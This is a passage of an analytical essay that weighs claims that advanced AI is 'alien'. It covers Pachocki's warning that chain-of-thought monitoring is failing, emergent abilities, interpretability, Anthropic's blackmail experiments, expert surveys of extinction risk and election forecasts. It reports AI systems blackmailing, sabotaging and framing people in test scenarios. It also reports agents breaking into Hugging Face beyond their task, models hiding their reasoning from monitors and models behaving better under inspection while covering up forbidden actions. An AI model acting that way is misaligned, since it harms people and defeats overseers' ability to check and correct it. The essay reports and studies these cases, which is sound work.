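Developers therefore need to check what a model has learned. OpenAI relied mainly on the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The company rewards good results but tries not to reward or punish the reasoning, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention there. Pachocki reports that this check is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any.

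Pachocki concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until the industry has shared safety standards. He wants those standards to become mandatory and to be enforced by outside auditors, governments or international bodies. He also calls on governments to make international coordination on AI a top priority.

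The word "alien" adds little to Pachocki's argument. It appears in the title and once near the end, where he warns against "an alien intellect exceeding our own". He bases most of his case for slowing down on the failing monitor, a more specific worry than anything in the 2023 talk, although he gives no figures for how far the monitor has failed. He doesn't mention Harris or Raskin, and there is no evidence that he took the word from them.

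Journalists and translators put it more dramatically. Fortune reported that he had compared AI to an alien life form. Puel (2026) presented the essay to French readers under the headline *Une intelligence surnaturelle est arrivée sur terre* ("A supernatural intelligence has arrived on Earth").

| Who | What is alien | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Kelly | How AI works | Wonder, and more kinds of AI |
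| Yudkowsky | How possible minds work and what they want | Caution about assuming human motives |
| Tetraspace | How a model works behind its friendly manner | Distrust of the manner |
| Harari | How AI thinks, and its power over decisions and stories | No release before safety; AI must identify itself |
| Clark | How AI agents deal with one another | Translation agents that stay loyal to people |
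| Pachocki | AI's origin in training, and so perhaps its values | A slowdown and international coordination |
| Harris and Raskin (2023) | AI's powers, and abilities nobody designed | Slower deployment; makers must show safety |

Kelly and Pachocki both believe that AI thinks differently from people, but Kelly wants more of it while Pachocki wants to slow down. So AI's different way of thinking cannot justify caution by itself. To make his case, Pachocki has to add that the models are becoming powerful, that their values may fail in new situations, and that his company is losing its best means of checking them.

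### Replies to Pachocki

OpenAI's own behaviour made it easy to criticise. In *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, Constantin (2026) pointed out that on the same day the company reported that AI agents did 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday in its research organisation. In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) found the argument circular, because Pachocki's strongest reason for training smarter models quickly is that they are needed to defend against other AI. The two positions can be reconciled if a laboratory trains only as fast as it can verify safety. But until there are mandatory standards, OpenAI decides for itself when it has verified enough.

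Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind: Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*, welcomed Pachocki's warning and found it more telling that, by Pachocki's account, OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research but gives priority to self-improvement and automated alignment research. If OpenAI can choose which abilities to develop, it could also choose to delay self-improvement, the one it fears.

On OpenAI's forum, a reader of Pachocki's essay objected that technology is not dangerous in itself: "It takes human hands and human wills to do evil." The Hugging Face attack is hard to reconcile with this view, since the agents went beyond the task people gave them.

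The broadest attack came from China, in *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026; roughly, "We can't let Silicon Valley's talk of AI brakes scare us"), an essay that the business site 虎嗅网 (Huxiu) republished from a WeChat account. It objects that calling AI "grown" likens engineers to gardeners, who have only limited responsibility for how a plant turns out. In fact, people write the objective, filter the data, choose the optimiser, approve the budget, and decide when to stop training and release the model.

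This is right about responsibility, but controlling the ingredients is not the same as controlling the result. OpenAI chose all the ingredients for the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Pachocki never mentions gardeners, but 观察者网's *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (2026), a sympathetic article on the Chinese news site Guancha, compared researchers to gardeners in a greenhouse the next day.

虎嗅网's essay also argues that people may be able to control something they cannot explain. For example, people don't conclude that the world should close its stock exchanges just because nobody can trace every cause of a financial crisis. The general point is correct, but the example also supports Pachocki's case, because exchanges do suspend trading when prices fall too fast. The essay also accuses him of treating AI as unknowable in principle. It says he should have written only that researchers lack a mature theory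 of generalisation (how models apply what they have learned to new situations), but he wrote almost exactly that.

It then traces the fear to Western stories in which a creation turns on its creator, from the golem to *Frankenstein* and *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde*. It contrasts these with a tale from the *Liezi*, a Daoist classic, in which the craftsman Yan Shi shows King Mu a singing and dancing puppet. When the puppet makes eyes at the king's concubines, the furious king wants to kill Yan Shi, who takes it apart to show that it is only leather, wood, glue and lacquer. Western stories may well explain why the fear spreads so easily, but not whether it is justified. Yan Shi could also open his creation and explain every part, which Pachocki cannot do with his.

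The objection about power is harder to answer. If everyone slows down, the leader keeps the lead, and whoever writes the safety standards or certifies the auditors can use that power against competitors. The essay compares this to export controls on chipmaking. Whether a slowdown protects the leader depends largely on the rule. A freeze on all development would favour OpenAI, but a limit on models above a certain level of ability would restrict the leaders first and let others catch up. Chinese companies would have reason to distrust even that limit if Americans alone decided who had reached it.

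The last complaint in the essay is that OpenAI has hidden its models' full reasoning from users since 2024. Pachocki says OpenAI did this mainly to protect the reasoning from pressure to look good, and partly to stop competitors from copying the models. Whatever the reason, outsiders can't check his claim that the monitor is failing.

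## Is advanced AI as incomprehensible as they say?

Researchers have published plenty of evidence on how well people understand large models. When Harris and Raskin say that nobody understands AI, they combine three claims: nobody can predict what the next model will be able to do, nobody can read its inner workings, and nobody can rely on its motives. Any of these could be true while the others are false.

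### How sudden are the jumps?

In 2023 Raskin supported the claim about prediction with graphs of models suddenly learning arithmetic and Persian. The graphs almost certainly came from *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022). Harris then read out a sentence from that paper, about dozens of emergent abilities with few compelling explanations, and credited it to Jeff Dean of Google, one of the paper's authors.

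Wei and colleagues concluded that nobody can predict an emergent ability simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models. Raskin went further, saying that "no one can actually predict when that'll happen." But forecasters may have something better to extrapolate than the scores on those graphs.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University made this argument seven weeks after the talk, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). The testers had marked a sum as correct only if the model got every digit right. Suppose a model has the same chance *p* of getting each digit right, and that a mistake in one digit does not affect the others. Its chance of getting a ten-digit answer wholly right is then

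P(all ten right) = *p*¹⁰

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 90% |

A model that improves from 0.80 to 0.95 on each digit has made steady progress, but its score on whole answers has gone from 11% to 60%. On a graph this looks like a sudden leap. (In real sums the digits do affect one another, because of carrying, so the formula is a simplification.)

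When Schaeffer and colleagues re-marked the arithmetic of OpenAI's GPT-3 models with a score that gave partial credit, the sudden leap in scores became a gradual rise. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, they found that over 92% of the apparent emergent abilities came from two scoring rules, one that gave credit only for an exact match and another that gave credit only for choosing the right option. They also made image-recognition models seem to have emergent abilities by choosing a strict enough score. Wei and colleagues had already raised the possibility that scoring methods produce these leaps, in the same passage as the sentence that Harris read out.

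Schaeffer and colleagues' result is good evidence against the "no one can predict" claim, because a forecaster who tracks how many digits are correct can estimate when whole answers will become reliable. It is weaker against the worry about surprise. An accountant can't use a total with only nine of its ten digits correct, and a hacker can't use a program that has to run without an error but doesn't, so for them the ability really does arrive quickly.

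Later researchers found that some jumps remain when the scoring changes. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval problem that a model cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers (the successive stages of calculation in the network), and no scoring rule can remove that threshold. But someone who knows how many layers the problem needs can predict exactly when the ability will appear, so a real jump isn't necessarily mysterious.

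A survey of the dispute, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), concludes that partial credit smooths some jumps but not others. One kind of jump that remains involves luck. When researchers train the same model many times from different random starting points, the copies can split into two groups, those that acquire a skill and those that don't. The average performance of many copies rises gradually as the models grow. But a laboratory usually trains its largest model only once, so it may not be able to predict from the average which group that model will fall into.

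OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, released five days after the talk, reported that the company had accurately predicted the model's pass rate on a set of programming problems from models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It also said that some abilities were still hard to predict. On one reasoning test, models had been getting worse as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

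Companies can therefore forecast general improvement much better than particular skills. A recent case in physics fits this pattern. According to the Harvard Gazette (2026), the physicist Alex Lupsasca derived new symmetries of black holes in a June 2025 paper, and thought very few people could have done it. That August he tried a new version of ChatGPT, which did the calculations in less than 30 minutes. OpenAI had prioritised coding and had not taught the model to work on complex physics problems. After Lupsasca got in touch, the company sped up the launch of a science programme.

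OpenAI surely expected its new model to be better at technical work in general, but it seems to have learned how good the model was at this work from someone outside the company. A developer that tests only for the skills it set out to improve will miss others, which is a reason to let many kinds of experts test a model before its release.

### Persian, nine-year-olds and chemistry

Raskin said that "no one knows why" models trained to answer questions only in English began answering them in Persian.

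This doesn't quite match the test that Wei and colleagues plotted. The models had no special training in answering English questions. The testers gave them a couple of worked examples in Persian, asked another question, and gave credit only for an exact match. Raskin may have been thinking of OpenAI's 2022 report that a model trained to follow instructions almost entirely in English could also follow them in other languages.

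*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) gives a partial answer to "why". In it, Anthropic researchers traced how a Claude model completes "the opposite of small is" in English, French and Chinese. Much of the internal activity was the same in all three, with language-specific parts at the beginning and end. The larger of two models they compared shared more than twice as much of its internal machinery between languages as the smaller one. If a model stores the idea of smallness once rather than separately for each language, what it learns from English can help it in Persian, and larger models should benefit more. The researchers did not test Persian, but their result makes the Persian case much less strange.

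The theory-of-mind ages came from Michal Kosinski, a psychologist at Stanford, who in February 2023 gave the GPT models false-belief tests designed for children. In one, a bag is full of popcorn but labeled "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag and can't see inside, reads the label. The correct answers are that the bag contains popcorn and that Sam believes it contains chocolate. Kosinski reported that OpenAI's model of January 2022 solved 70% of the tasks, like a seven-year-old, and its model of November 2022 solved 93%, like a nine-year-old.

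Tomer Ullman, a psychologist at Harvard, replied within weeks by changing the stories slightly. In one version, the bag is transparent, so Sam can see the popcorn and the label should not fool Sam. The model still answered that Sam believed the bag was full of chocolate. A child who gave that answer would not have understood the story. The model had probably learned the usual pattern of such puzzles from the many examples in its training text.

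Kosinski then revised the test so that a model could much less easily pass it just by recognising patterns. In the version that the journal PNAS published in 2024, a model got credit for a task only if it also solved control stories in which the character's belief was true, and versions with the contents and label swapped. Under this scoring, the November 2022 model, which Harris and Raskin had compared to a nine-year-old in their talk, solved 20% of the tasks. GPT-4 solved 75%, which Kosinski compared to a six-year-old's performance.

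So Harris and Raskin greatly overstated what the model of their day could do, but they were right that the skill was improving. In another 2024 study, in Nature Human Behaviour, James Strachan and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched or beat people on tests of understanding false beliefs, hints and misdirection. It did worse at recognising a faux pas, apparently because it tended not to give a definite answer.

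The comparison with children is misleading. A nine-year-old who passes a false-belief test can also keep a secret, hold a grudge and notice that a parent is upset, whereas a model that passes has shown only that it can pass the test. The talk made the comparison more misleading by calling the test score a "strategy level". To pass, the model has to work out what a character in a story believes, but it does not have to outwit anyone.

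Harris's last example was the most alarming. He said researchers had discovered, he believed in the previous week, that the models had "silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry". He said ChatGPT was better at chemistry than many AIs built for it, and that companies had given over 100 million people the ability to make nerve gas from materials sold at Home Depot, an American hardware chain.

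Later that month, Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut made a similar claim on Twitter. According to Gizmodo, he wrote that ChatGPT had learned advanced chemistry although nobody had built that in, that it "decided to teach itself," and that it then shared its knowledge with anyone. He added, "Something is coming. We aren't ready." Murphy named no source, but his wording is close to the talk's, and Harris and Raskin had taken their presentation to Washington.

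AI experts told Gizmodo that Murphy's claims were nonsense and could distract people from real problems such as regulating data and making algorithms transparent. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell replied to him on Twitter that every sentence in his description was incorrect.

That was a little harsh, since no programmer wrote rules of chemistry into ChatGPT. But the model didn't decide to learn chemistry. OpenAI's engineers trained it on text that included the subject. Murphy described an unplanned result as something the model intended, and Harris had already partly done the same with the phrase "taught themselves", despite his disclaimer about minds and goals.

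The claim also exaggerated how good the models were. Chemistry World's *Interpreting the impact of AI large language models on chemistry*, written soon after the release of GPT-4, reported that the models struggled to identify simple chemical structures. A poisoner also needs more than facts, because they have to obtain the ingredients and get the reactions to work safely. Harris offered no evidence that ChatGPT could help with those steps.

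But within a few years, much of what he said about the models had become true. Chemistry World's *Large language models are better than humans at answering chemistry questions* reported that models outperformed human chemists in every topic covered by a test called ChemBench, although they could not apply chemical reasoning reliably or judge when they were wrong. The second weakness is dangerous in itself, because someone who asks about mixing chemicals may get a confident wrong answer.

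### What can researchers read inside a model?

Engineers can look at every number in their own models, including the parameters and the activations, which are the temporary values the network calculates as it processes text. But reading billions of numbers doesn't explain what a model is doing, so interpretability researchers try to translate them into statements such as "this part represents the Golden Gate Bridge" or "the model is planning a rhyme".

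In the same 2025 study, Anthropic researchers replaced parts of the model with a more readable substitute and traced which parts influenced which others while the model added 36 and 59. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out the last digit exactly, using the fact that 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95.

Nobody had programmed that method into the model. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, its reply described the procedure taught at school, adding the units and carrying the one. It had learned to add and, separately, to explain addition as people do. So a model's account of its own method can be wrong even when its answer is right, which matters to anyone who plans to supervise AI by asking it questions.

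The researchers' method gave them a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations captured just part of what the model did. A prompt of a few dozen words could take a person hours to analyse.

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues came closer to what a supervisor would want. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they looked for concepts that Claude is ready to put into words but may never write down. They used the Jacobian, a table of how much each output of a function changes when each input changes slightly. Applied to a language model, it can show which internal patterns would push the model towards a particular word, even if that word never appears.

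Gurnee and colleagues found a small set of such patterns, which they call the J-space, on top of much more automatic processing. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Claude reports what is in the J-space when asked what it is thinking about, and can bring a concept into it on request. Claude is much less able to report the rest of its processing. Anthropic did not design this arrangement, which appeared during training. The researchers compare it to the difference between what people can consciously report and what their brains do automatically, but take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

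The discovery partly supports Harris and Raskin, because it is a clear example of an internal structure that no engineer intended. But it also gives engineers a way to see reasoning that the model leaves out of its answer, which the pair said in 2023 the technology could not do. Anthropic has other tools of this sort, including one that it says trains Claude to translate its internal activity into ordinary text.

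These tools cannot rule out that a model contains something they have missed. The J-space holds what a model is ready to say, and most of the processing lies outside it. Researchers learn something definite if they find a plan to deceive, but they may miss one by looking in the wrong place. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), a review by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and many universities, still counted predicting a model's behaviour and abilities among the unsolved problems.

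Two leading teams have since stopped making complete understanding their main goal. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems and measuring progress by results. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, described a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December 2026. After years of trying to break models down into parts and describe how they fit together, the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour and finding its causes.

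This could be a sign of defeat or of usefulness. Some of Lindsey's reasons point to usefulness, since investigators now need to know what a model was "thinking" when it did something wrong, but another is worrying. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Pachocki made the same complaint in September. Researchers can see further inside a model than they could in 2023, but they also have more to look for because models write down less of their reasoning.

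Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that this opacity underlies many of AI's risks. If developers do not understand how their models work, he wrote, they cannot meaningfully predict harmful behaviour or rule it out. He added that the same ignorance makes it hard to find solid evidence that the danger is large. The second point is awkward for campaigners, because it means a lack of understanding is not evidence of a threat.

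### Can anyone rely on its motives?

In the 2023 talk Harris predicted how models would respond to training. Developers reward good behaviour and bop the AI on the nose for bad behaviour, he said, so imagine doing that to a nine-year-old: "As soon as you leave the room", the child will stop doing what you asked. He also said that there was "no research" on making models behave in the longer term. There was already a fair amount, and some of it has since tested his prediction. ("Motive" here means whatever makes a model pursue one result over another. It need not involve feelings.)

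Anthropic's blackmail experiment gave the company a way to measure the problem. In *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), researchers put Claude Sonnet 4 into fictional situations where it had a strong goal and could pursue it unethically, by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did such things 22% of the time on average. The researchers then trained copies of the model on different material and tested them again.

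| Extra training | Rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | about 3% |
| A larger set of those examples | about 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

The first and most obvious kind of training barely worked, although every example showed the AI behaving well in a situation much like the test. Explaining the reasons for good behavior worked far better. The last row is the most surprising, because in those conversations the AI faces no temptation and takes no action. It only helps a person who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking the rules. Although this material was less like the test, the researchers needed only about one twenty-eighth as much of it to match the results of the larger set of examples.

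The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Before training, the researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's description of how Claude should behave and why. Without that step, the rate of misbehaviour went back up to 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues also looked for the cause. Anthropic's safety training for Claude 4 consisted almost entirely of chats, which did not prepare the model for situations where it could use tools and act. The researchers think the model then fell back on patterns from the text it was first trained on and treated the test as the opening of a dramatic story. In many such stories, the AI turns bad. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. When the researchers trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of admirable AIs, its rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%.

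These results are encouraging, but when Anthropic trained models on situations like the test, the models did better on that test and no better on separate audits for other misbehaviour. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had this training and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. A company that trained this way could easily believe it had fixed the underlying problem when it had only improved the model's behaviour on the test.

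Harris's comparison to a child who misbehaves when the adult leaves is therefore partly right. Training can produce good behaviour that doesn't extend to situations the training didn't cover. But the child knows the rule and breaks it on purpose, whereas in the researchers' explanation, the model had never learned what to do in that situation, so it followed a script from elsewhere. A developer can address this by teaching the model more broadly.

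It is still hard to predict what a given piece of training will teach a model. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on the same examples of good behaviour, but the models ended up with different values because they had first been trained on different documents about how they were supposed to behave. Someone who inspected only the examples could not have told the two models apart.

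In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind describe a similar puzzle. Developers often train a model on answers written by another model, the teacher. If the teacher has a bad habit, the new model often picks it up even when developers remove the answers that display it. For some habits, including blackmail in the Anthropic scenario and confusion about the date, the researchers could fix the problem by having a different teacher answer certain prompts, but not by deleting those prompts. They call this "spooky" generalisation, and they have not found which features of the data pass on the habit.

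Lindsey concluded in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. His conclusion carries weight because he heads a team at the company that published the most hopeful results seven months earlier. He also says that Claude and other AI systems have used cyber exploits against real people and systems and have tried to cover up things they were not allowed to do. Such incidents are stronger evidence than an invented story about an executive's affair.

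That does not make today's models hostile. An Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub (2025) judged most current models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. The researcher would probably choose what Claude 3 Opus would want on reflection over what an average person would want, but remains very worried about future models. These views are consistent if what works for a chatbot may fail for a system that acts alone for days on tasks that nobody can easily check.

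A mind can also have strange motives and still be reliable. A guide dog, for example, stops at the kerb even though it does not want what its owner wants. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that an AI with alien motives could still follow instructions safely "on the inputs that matter", meaning the situations it will really meet. He is responding to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who believe that any superhuman AI built with current methods would have alien goals and would kill everyone in pursuing them.

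The argument leaves developers with a better problem, though still a difficult one. They would have to know which situations matter and how an AI will behave in them, but they would not have to make it human inside. The evidence from 2026 is that developers can often improve this behaviour but often cannot tell how far the improvement extends.

### A library or a power station?

Some researchers think it is a mistake to look for a mind inside the machine. Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argued in Science in March 2025 that large models are "cultural and social technologies". In their view, a model is mainly a new way for people to use what others have written and learned, so it belongs with writing, print, libraries, markets and bureaucracies. Farrell and Shalizi suggested something similar in their 2023 reply to the shoggoth metaphor. A market condenses the knowledge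 of millions of buyers and sellers into a price, and a language model does something similar with text.

This view explains several of Harris and Raskin's examples better than "alien" does. ChatGPT knows chemistry because chemists wrote it down. It can pass a false-belief test partly because psychologists published so many of them. The best evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why*, where the apparent instinct for self-preservation behind the model's blackmail looks a lot like a science fiction plot and becomes weaker when researchers add better stories to the training data.

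The cultural view also raises questions that people tend to forget when they picture AI as an alien, such as who wrote the material, who gets paid for it, and whose perspective gets lost in the summary.

Farrell and colleagues' view fits the systems of 2026 less well. Developers now train models on problems with checkable solutions and reward whatever method works, including methods that nobody has written down. A model trained this way can learn from its own successes as well as from human culture. Unlike libraries, AI systems can also carry out research projects, and OpenAI's agents broke into another company, Hugging Face. Farrell and colleagues could answer that bureaucracies act in the world too, and sometimes do things that none of their members wanted. That is a fair reply, but they would be conceding that the technology can act, which is most of what worries Harris.

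Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, describe AI differently in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they expect it to change society over decades. A normal technology can still be important, and they count electricity and the internet as examples. Turning a new method into useful products takes longer than inventing it, and people, firms and laws then need time to adapt. Factory owners took around 40 years to get the full benefit of electricity, because they had to rebuild their factories around it.

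Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish intelligence from power, which the word "alien" conflates. A clever system can do little damage without access to money, machines or networks, and people decide what access it gets. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more and more human work to consist of controlling AI, and they recommend methods that engineers already use for unreliable parts and untrustworthy users, such as audits, monitoring and giving a system no more access than it needs. None of these methods requires anyone to understand the machine completely. This approach is also more useful than the idea of an alien for understanding an incident like the Hugging Face attack, because it focuses on how the agents got out of their test and what they could reach.

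OpenAI's heavy use of agents in its own research is a problem for their timetable. Adoption is slow when a hospital has to retrain its staff and satisfy regulators, but an AI laboratory can use a new model the day it finishes training. If that speeds up work on the next model, slow adoption in hospitals and factories will not delay the development of new models, though it may still give society time to decide where to use them.

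The other difficulty is control. Audits and monitoring work well on a machine such as a power station, which fails in the same way whether or not an inspector is present. Some of the models of 2026 have behaved better during inspections and tried afterwards to hide what they had done. This makes Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to limit access more important, since limits still work when the inspector has missed something. It also makes the advice more expensive to follow, because an agent with very little access is not worth much to the company that bought it.

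## Have their facts and forecasts held up?

Early in the 2023 talk, Harris said that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance that humans would go extinct "from our inability to control AI". He asked the audience whether they would board a plane if half the engineers who made it gave it a 10% chance of going down. Harari and colleagues opened their Times essay with the same comparison, and the statistic became the pair's best-known figure. The talk also contained several forecasts, some with dates that have now passed.

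### Half of which researchers?

The figure comes from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, wrote to about 4,271 people who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two major machine learning conferences. It got 738 replies, some of them partial, a response rate of 17%.

Each person received a random selection of the questions, and only 162 people answered the one Harris quoted. They gave a probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%, so half of them did say 10% or more.

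Harris left out disempowerment, which people could survive. Harari and colleagues restored it in their essay but introduced two other errors. They wrote that "over 700" people had been asked the question, but that is roughly how many took the survey as a whole. They also described these people as "top academics and researchers behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", but AI Impacts had chosen people who had published a conference paper, wherever they worked.

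They also dropped the words about control and wrote only of a risk "from future A.I. systems". AI Impacts had asked a different random group of 149 people a very similar question, and their median answer was 5%. So the claim that half said 10% or more is not true as the essay worded it.

The two medians are odd, because extinction through loss of control is only one way AI could cause extinction and can't be more likely than all the ways combined. AI Impacts suggested that the gap might be due to chance, since different people answered each question, or that people might find a more detailed story easier to believe. Chance is a poor explanation, because the gap appeared again in the next survey. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that survey's responses from 2,778 researchers who had published at one or more of six venues.

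| Cause of extinction or similar disempowerment | 2022 answers | 2022 median | 2023 answers | 2023 median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 5% |
| Human inability to control AI | 162 | 10% | 661 | 10% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | Not asked | – | 655 | 5% |

Harris therefore quoted the result from the question wording that produces the highest number. Still, between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. It would have been fair, and almost as alarming, to say "between a third and a half of AI researchers."

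### Can anyone trust the number?

The small sample is less of a problem than it looks. If 162 people are a random sample of a larger group, the usual margin of error for a result near 50% is

1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 162) ≈ 0.08

or about eight percentage points either way. The larger 2023 sample gave nearly the same answer.

A bigger worry is that people who fear AI may be more willing to fill in a survey about it. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress" and that about 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Among respondents who had given little or no thought to the effects of smarter-than-human machines, the median estimate was still 5%. Her reply is a good answer to the suspicion that a few committed pessimists produced the result, but it can't show what the 85% who never replied would have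 said.

According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, some critics argue that the framing of the questions promotes the idea of extinction, and the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part. Grace and colleagues cite a related study in which college graduates' estimates of AI's existential risk differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when people first saw the odds of other unlikely events.

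AI researchers may be less easily swayed, but nobody can check their forecasts against a record of past extinctions. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents, though experts in AI, have no known skill at forecasting. A 10% answer is best read as meaning that the respondent can't rule out extinction and takes the risk seriously.

Newer surveys have had similar results, though they measure different things. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that the experts least familiar with AI safety were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Learning about AI safety may make experts more worried, or worried experts may be more likely to read about it.

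In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. Campaigners should cite this finding carefully, because a $100 billion financial loss counted as catastrophic even if nobody died. Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development. In Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey, 35% of respondents had preferred slower progress and 38% faster.

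### The engineers and the plane

The researchers in the survey were guessing about machines that did not exist yet, whereas an aircraft engineer who predicts a crash can point to a cracked part or a failed test. The question Harris quoted also had no deadline. Most of the researchers may not have worked on anything like GPT-4, and someone who had published on robot arms counted as much as someone who trained large language models.

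The plane comparison also leaves out the possible benefits. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and many gave sizeable chances to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. A passenger with a 10% chance of dying on the flight should not take it for a holiday, but the decision is harder if the flight is to a hospital for a treatment available nowhere else, and that passenger may still want the engineers to fix the plane first.

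But the comparison is stronger now, because some of the people who build the systems say something similar. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warned of "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond human understanding or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create the tools for deliberately slowing AI development. The signatories included the chief scientist of OpenAI and a co-founder of Anthropic.

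In September, CBS News (2026) reported that a leading Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" at more than 10%, after a colleague had resigned over similar concerns. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) identifies the researcher as Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, and gives the time frame as the next decade. It also lists Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, at about 50% with no date. It reports that Marcus Williams of OpenAI said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown.

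These people are much more like the engineers in Harris's story. But they are volunteers, so their views can't establish what half of their colleagues think. The July statement also contains no probability.

Harris's basic point holds despite much of this. The chance of a fatal crash on a scheduled airline flight is well under one in a million. If the researchers had overestimated the danger a thousandfold, the true figure would be one in 10,000, and no regulator would let a plane with that risk of a fatal crash carry passengers.

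### The last human election

"2024 will be the last human election," Raskin told the audience. According to The Singju Post's transcript, he immediately explained that humans might remain as figureheads, but "whoever has the greater compute power will win". He said AI would write the messages, test them on the whole population and run bots that spent years befriending voters to persuade them. In the essay, the claim became that the 2028 US presidential race "might no longer be run by humans".

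So the forecast is strictly about the elections after 2024. But if AI was about to take over campaigning, some of that should already have been visible in 2024.

In January 2024 a political consultant used an AI clone of Joe Biden's voice in phone calls urging thousands of New Hampshire voters not to vote in the primary. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who call AI a normal technology, examined 78 uses of AI in that year's elections around the world, collected by Wired, and found no intent to deceive in 39 of them. They judged that equally misleading material would have been cheap to make without AI in most of the other cases. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during major elections that year.

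These studies count the fakes that people noticed, so they would miss a convincing chatbot conversation. In an experiment published in Nature in 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had people talk to chatbots about the 2024 presidential candidates before the vote. A bot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a television advertisement. Chatbots could therefore shift voters' views in 2024, at least among people whom researchers had recruited to talk to them, but campaigns still had to find voters willing to do the same.

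The 2026 midterms were the first national elections in the United States after 2024, the supposed last human election. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale describes candidates arguing about AI, the jobs it might take and the electricity its data centres use. According to the newsletter Transformer, the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly. That is only a rough test of "greater compute wins", because an industry can own computers without using them to campaign. But it is hard to find any sign in the result that computing power decided the election.

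Raskin's forecast has not held up so far. The essay's more cautious version could still come true in the 2028 race, although neither he nor his co-authors explained how anyone would tell that humans were no longer running it.

### Voices, faces and identity cards

Raskin had recently seen software that could imitate a voice from three seconds of audio, and had asked an AI to generate state identity cards. He concluded that 2023 was "the year that all content-based verification breaks", meaning any check that relies on how someone sounds or looks. Harris compared such checks to locks and said, "we just unlocked all those locks".

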